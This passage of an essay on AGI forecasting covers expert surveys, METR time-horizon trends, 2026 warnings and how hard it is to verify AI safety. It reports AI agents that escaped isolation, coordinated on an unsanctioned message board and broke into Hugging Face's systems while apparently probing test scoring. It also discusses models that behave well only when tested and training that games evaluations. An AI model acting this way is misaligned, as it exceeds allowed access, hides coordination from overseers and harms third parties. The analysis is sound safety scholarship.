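The forecast date for tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the last two surveys, which gave researchers an obvious reason to revise their forecasts. But the date for occupations had moved about 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, even though AI progressed rapidly in that period. Researchers also dated 32 narrower tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Many of these tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for general AI much more than their forecasts for the narrower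 steps toward it.

One of the narrower forecasts has already failed badly. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, furthest away, at 27 years, ten years later than installing the wiring in a new house. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes about three years after the survey. The 27-year forecast, which points to 2050, also fits poorly with the survey's forecast that machines would be better than people at everything by 2047.

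AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when its *FAQ* described the survey's methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many AI optimists, because optimists are more likely to enter the field.

Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording than estimates of dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered as one chance in some number, with examples of rare events for comparison, their median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

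### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, but they were predicting when more than half of their own panel would agree that AGI exists. The system also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. A panellist who expected AGI in 2040, but expected colleagues to take five years to recognise it, should have answered 2045. The panel finished on 11 May 2026, before that year's major mathematical results.

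People at or close to the leading companies gave much earlier dates, though often for narrower events. In May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The March 2028 date is a target, not a median forecast, and a company that sells AI has reasons to choose an exciting one. In a November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

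In November Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano took the more cautious side in the Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, so he does not have a long record of raising false alarms. He was describing a danger and gave no probability.

Forecasters have not consistently revised their AGI dates in one direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters and finds that they mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025, so anyone who had extended the 2024 revisions would have been wrong about 2025. Everyone in the sample who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer again.

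### Why the old cases might apply

AI most resembles the old cases in that its best systems are private. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with a model that nobody outside Anthropic could use, and the public learned of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui three months after it happened. Outsiders who judge AI by the products on sale therefore see an earlier stage of the technology than its developers do.

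Inside information can matter a great deal, as a recent episode shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined how fast research was moving inside Anthropic in October 2026. It estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

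The group had a detailed model of AI progress, and less than three months earlier even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, had given even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. After METR's report, the whole group expected it in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They were already among the outsiders most alarmed about AI, and information from inside one company still surprised them. However, METR's estimate is rough, and another report could reverse this large shift in their forecast.

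Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) measured a broader difference between insiders and outsiders in *The AI expectations gap*. Among the Anthropic staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, while 5 percent of American workers expected the same for their own jobs. The staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an AI company and profit if it succeeds. Insiders can be wrong, as Ford's and Lyft's executives were about self-driving cars.

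The missing steps are also unknown, as they were for Szilard before fission. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that judgment may be one of them. AI has improved fastest at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and is weaker at tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Nobody knows whether one change could fix that weakness, as a different choice of egg did in cloning, or whether it will persist like the problems of heat and instability in fusion.

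### Why they might not

AGI differs from the chain reaction in that anyone can follow much of the progress towards it. The best-known public series is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

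chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon means the system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

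METR first estimated, in 2025, that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes an update that found much faster growth since 2024, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but if they double every four months, that error would shift the date of reaching any given level by only about five months.

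Public series like this have made some good forecasts possible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five tests related to AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did less well with METR's series. On 20 April 2026, the longest task on which any measured system succeeded 80 percent of the time was 1.5 hours long, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. A doubling every seven months gives that figure, while a doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts may have used an older estimate of a reliable trend.

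It is less certain that the trend measures the right thing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had by the spring of 2026. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these capabilities have become harder to measure.

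*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures from inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, the horizons forecasters infer for current models are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's staff see in their own research, and 41 times as long as those Google's staff see. If both series doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would put real work only about twenty months behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay is getting longer. METR's tasks are well defined and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that somebody has to judge.

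AGI also has no obvious equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight on 17 December 1903. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so AI will pass people in some occupations long before others. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI arrives only when AI has passed people in every non-physical occupation. By then people will have seen years of partial successes, and few should be as surprised as the physicists at Farm Hall were.

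Self-improvement could bring back a threshold, though. Suppose each step of progress leads to AI that contributes k further steps, as each neutron in the Chicago pile led to k more. While k is below 1, total progress is 1/(1 − k) times what people achieve alone. A speed-up of 1.7 would correspond to a k of about 0.41. At 0.8 the speed-up would be fivefold, and at 1 it would have no limit. This is only an analogy, because a shortage of computing power or slow experiments could hold k down, and the neutrons faced no such limits. But it shows how progress could look gradual for years and then accelerate sharply, even with good public measurements.

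The insider's advantage carries over to AGI better than the complete surprise does, because outsiders can see roughly how fast AI is improving at tasks that a computer can score. It is uncertain how much of the remaining work consists of such tasks, and this can't be determined from that trend.

### The alarm of 2026

Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that there would be no fire alarm for AGI can now be checked against nine years of events. He imagined that a flood of frightening results might lead sober people to say AGI was fifteen years away, and that very blatant signs might make it acceptable to say ten.

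In 2026, people in senior jobs publicly gave much shorter periods. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and thought that what people did in the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned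 wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

The nearest thing to an alarm was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Yudkowsky thought an alarm would create common knowledge, but that AI would never have one. The signatories asked the American government to help develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

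A clearer warning sign came that same month. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

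By the autumn, most of the public was worried about AI. In an October poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Neither poll shows how much the break-in contributed to these views, since people were also worried about their jobs.

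Governments responded in different ways. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press, and then set up a task force on superintelligence. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month.

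Yudkowsky was right that no event would settle the argument. Even after a break-in by hundreds of AI agents and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some experts expect AGI within two years and others around 2050. He seems to have been wrong about embarrassment, since saying that AI may soon be dangerous no longer makes a person look odd. This changed over several years through statements, resignations, surveys and incidents, much as Grace had described. Grace's account is no guarantee that such a gradual response will be fast enough.

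Competition may be a bigger obstacle than embarrassment. Unlike someone who leaves a smoky room while others stay, a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* names this "intense competitive pressure" as the reason nobody does so, and Trump gave competition with China as a reason for not slowing down. An alarm that everyone heard would not remove this pressure, although it might make an agreement easier to reach.

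### Could safety be nearer than it feels?

If not knowing how to do something is weak evidence of how far away it is, the same should hold for making AI safe. The central problem is alignment, which means getting AI systems to want and do what people intend. In 2017, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay did not expect a satisfactory solution within fifty years. That estimate may be no better founded than Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away.

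OpenAI was far more hopeful. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023, it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then have it do most of the remaining work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Seven months of the four years remain, and nobody has announced a solution. As with the fusion plans of 1976, the deadline depended on support that did not last, so missing it would not prove that the problem itself needed longer.

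Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set two dates for progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Amodei was also willing to bet that within five to ten years researchers would have something like a medical scanner for even very advanced AI. He feared that this would be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Neither the 2027 goal nor the longer forecast has come due.

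Two later documents from Anthropic show how hard it is to tell how close the field is. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from behaving well oneself. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Alignment needs results like this because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet.

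In December Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings can both be true, since a method can carry over well in one set of experiments while most training does not. Together they put researchers in a position like the Wrights' in the autumn of 1901, when the brothers had some good measurements, some that made no sense, and no way to tell whether the next season would bring a thousand glides or another failure.

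One reason to expect AI safety to take longer than a single clever idea would suggest is that it has to work reliably, as a driverless taxi does. The cloning of Dolly needed only one success in 277 attempts, but a safety method that failed on one powerful system in 277 could still lead to disaster.

### No test that settles it

Nobody can test a claim to have made AI safe as clearly as people could test some earlier breakthroughs. A few witnesses with a stopwatch could establish that the Wrights had flown, and Fermi's instruments showed that a nuclear chain reaction was sustaining itself.

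Testing is hard partly because the worst failures may be very rare. By the reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, ruling out a rate of one disaster per billion tasks would take about three billion tests without a disaster. Companies can at least test driverless cars on real roads, but testing an AI system in the situations that matter most, such as when it has a real chance to take control of its developers' computers, would create the risk that the test is meant to measure.

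A system might also behave well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is like this. Such a model would pass every test, and so would a safe one. The chance would therefore still be 10 percent after a thousand perfect scores, and more tests of the same sort wouldn't change it.

A method that improves test scores may not improve behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training models directly on cases like those in their test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits. Similarly, the ZETA fusion machine produced real neutrons, but they did not come from fusion in its hot gas.

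Mathematical proof can only partly help with AI safety. Lean could certify the Riemann hypothesis because specialists had agreed on a precise statement of it, but there is no such statement for "this system will not harm people". Stuart Russell wrote in 2020 that researchers were "only just beginning to get a handle" on analysing even the simplest real decision-making systems. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* quotes this and doubts that researchers have a much better handle on it now.

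Researchers can test smaller claims. For example, they can plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether colleagues using a new method find it. Repeated over several years, such trials might give safety research something like the Chicago team's measurements of k. They would still not show whether planted flaws resemble the ones that arise on their own.

A forecast of a breakthrough in safety is hard to check, because the breakthrough could already exist and go unrecognised, as flight did until 1908, or people could announce one that later turns out not to work. Failure is much easier to establish, since a single break-in shows that a system was not under control.

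### Help from AI and the case for an early start

The main reply to pessimism about safety, made in OpenAI's 2023 plan, is that if AI speeds up research, it can speed up safety research too. Problems that would take people decades might then take a few years. People who expect AI to surprise experts in mathematics have reason to consider that it might also surprise experts in safety research.

The difficulty of checking results weakens this reply. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of methods by which AI improves itself, concludes that they all depend on a reliable signal of what counts as better. Proof checkers provide that signal in mathematics, and test scores provide it in much of AI research. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a form of safety work. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.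 The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that they fall short on open-ended tasks.

AI may speed up both capabilities research and safety research, but not equally. Suppose that, at the old pace, dangerous AI is six years away and a way to control it is eight years away, leaving a dangerous period of two years. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI arrives in three years and the way to control it in four, so the dangerous period shrinks to one year. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 20 percent faster, the way to control it arrives after nearly seven years and the dangerous period lasts almost four. The second case looks closer to METR's results of November 2026, though those results describe current models, and judgment may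 be the next ability to improve suddenly.

The argument for working on safety early holds even if AGI is not near. Suppose AGI has a constant 3 percent chance of arriving each year, which puts it 33 years away on average, and safety needs ten years of work. The chance that AGI arrives before the work is done is 26 percent if people start now and 37 percent if they wait five years for clearer signs. The reader who in 2017 expected alignment to take more than fifty years drew the same conclusion, and thought serious work worthwhile even if superhuman AI was certain to be a century away.

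The best objection is that early researchers may study the wrong thing. In 2017 few people expected that language models would be the systems they needed to make safe, and some earlier theory has had little application to them. But some early work carried over. That year Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by having people choose the better of two short video clips. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots helpful. It has not solved alignment, and Christiano's warning in Toronto was partly about training that rewards AI for scoring well instead of for helping people.
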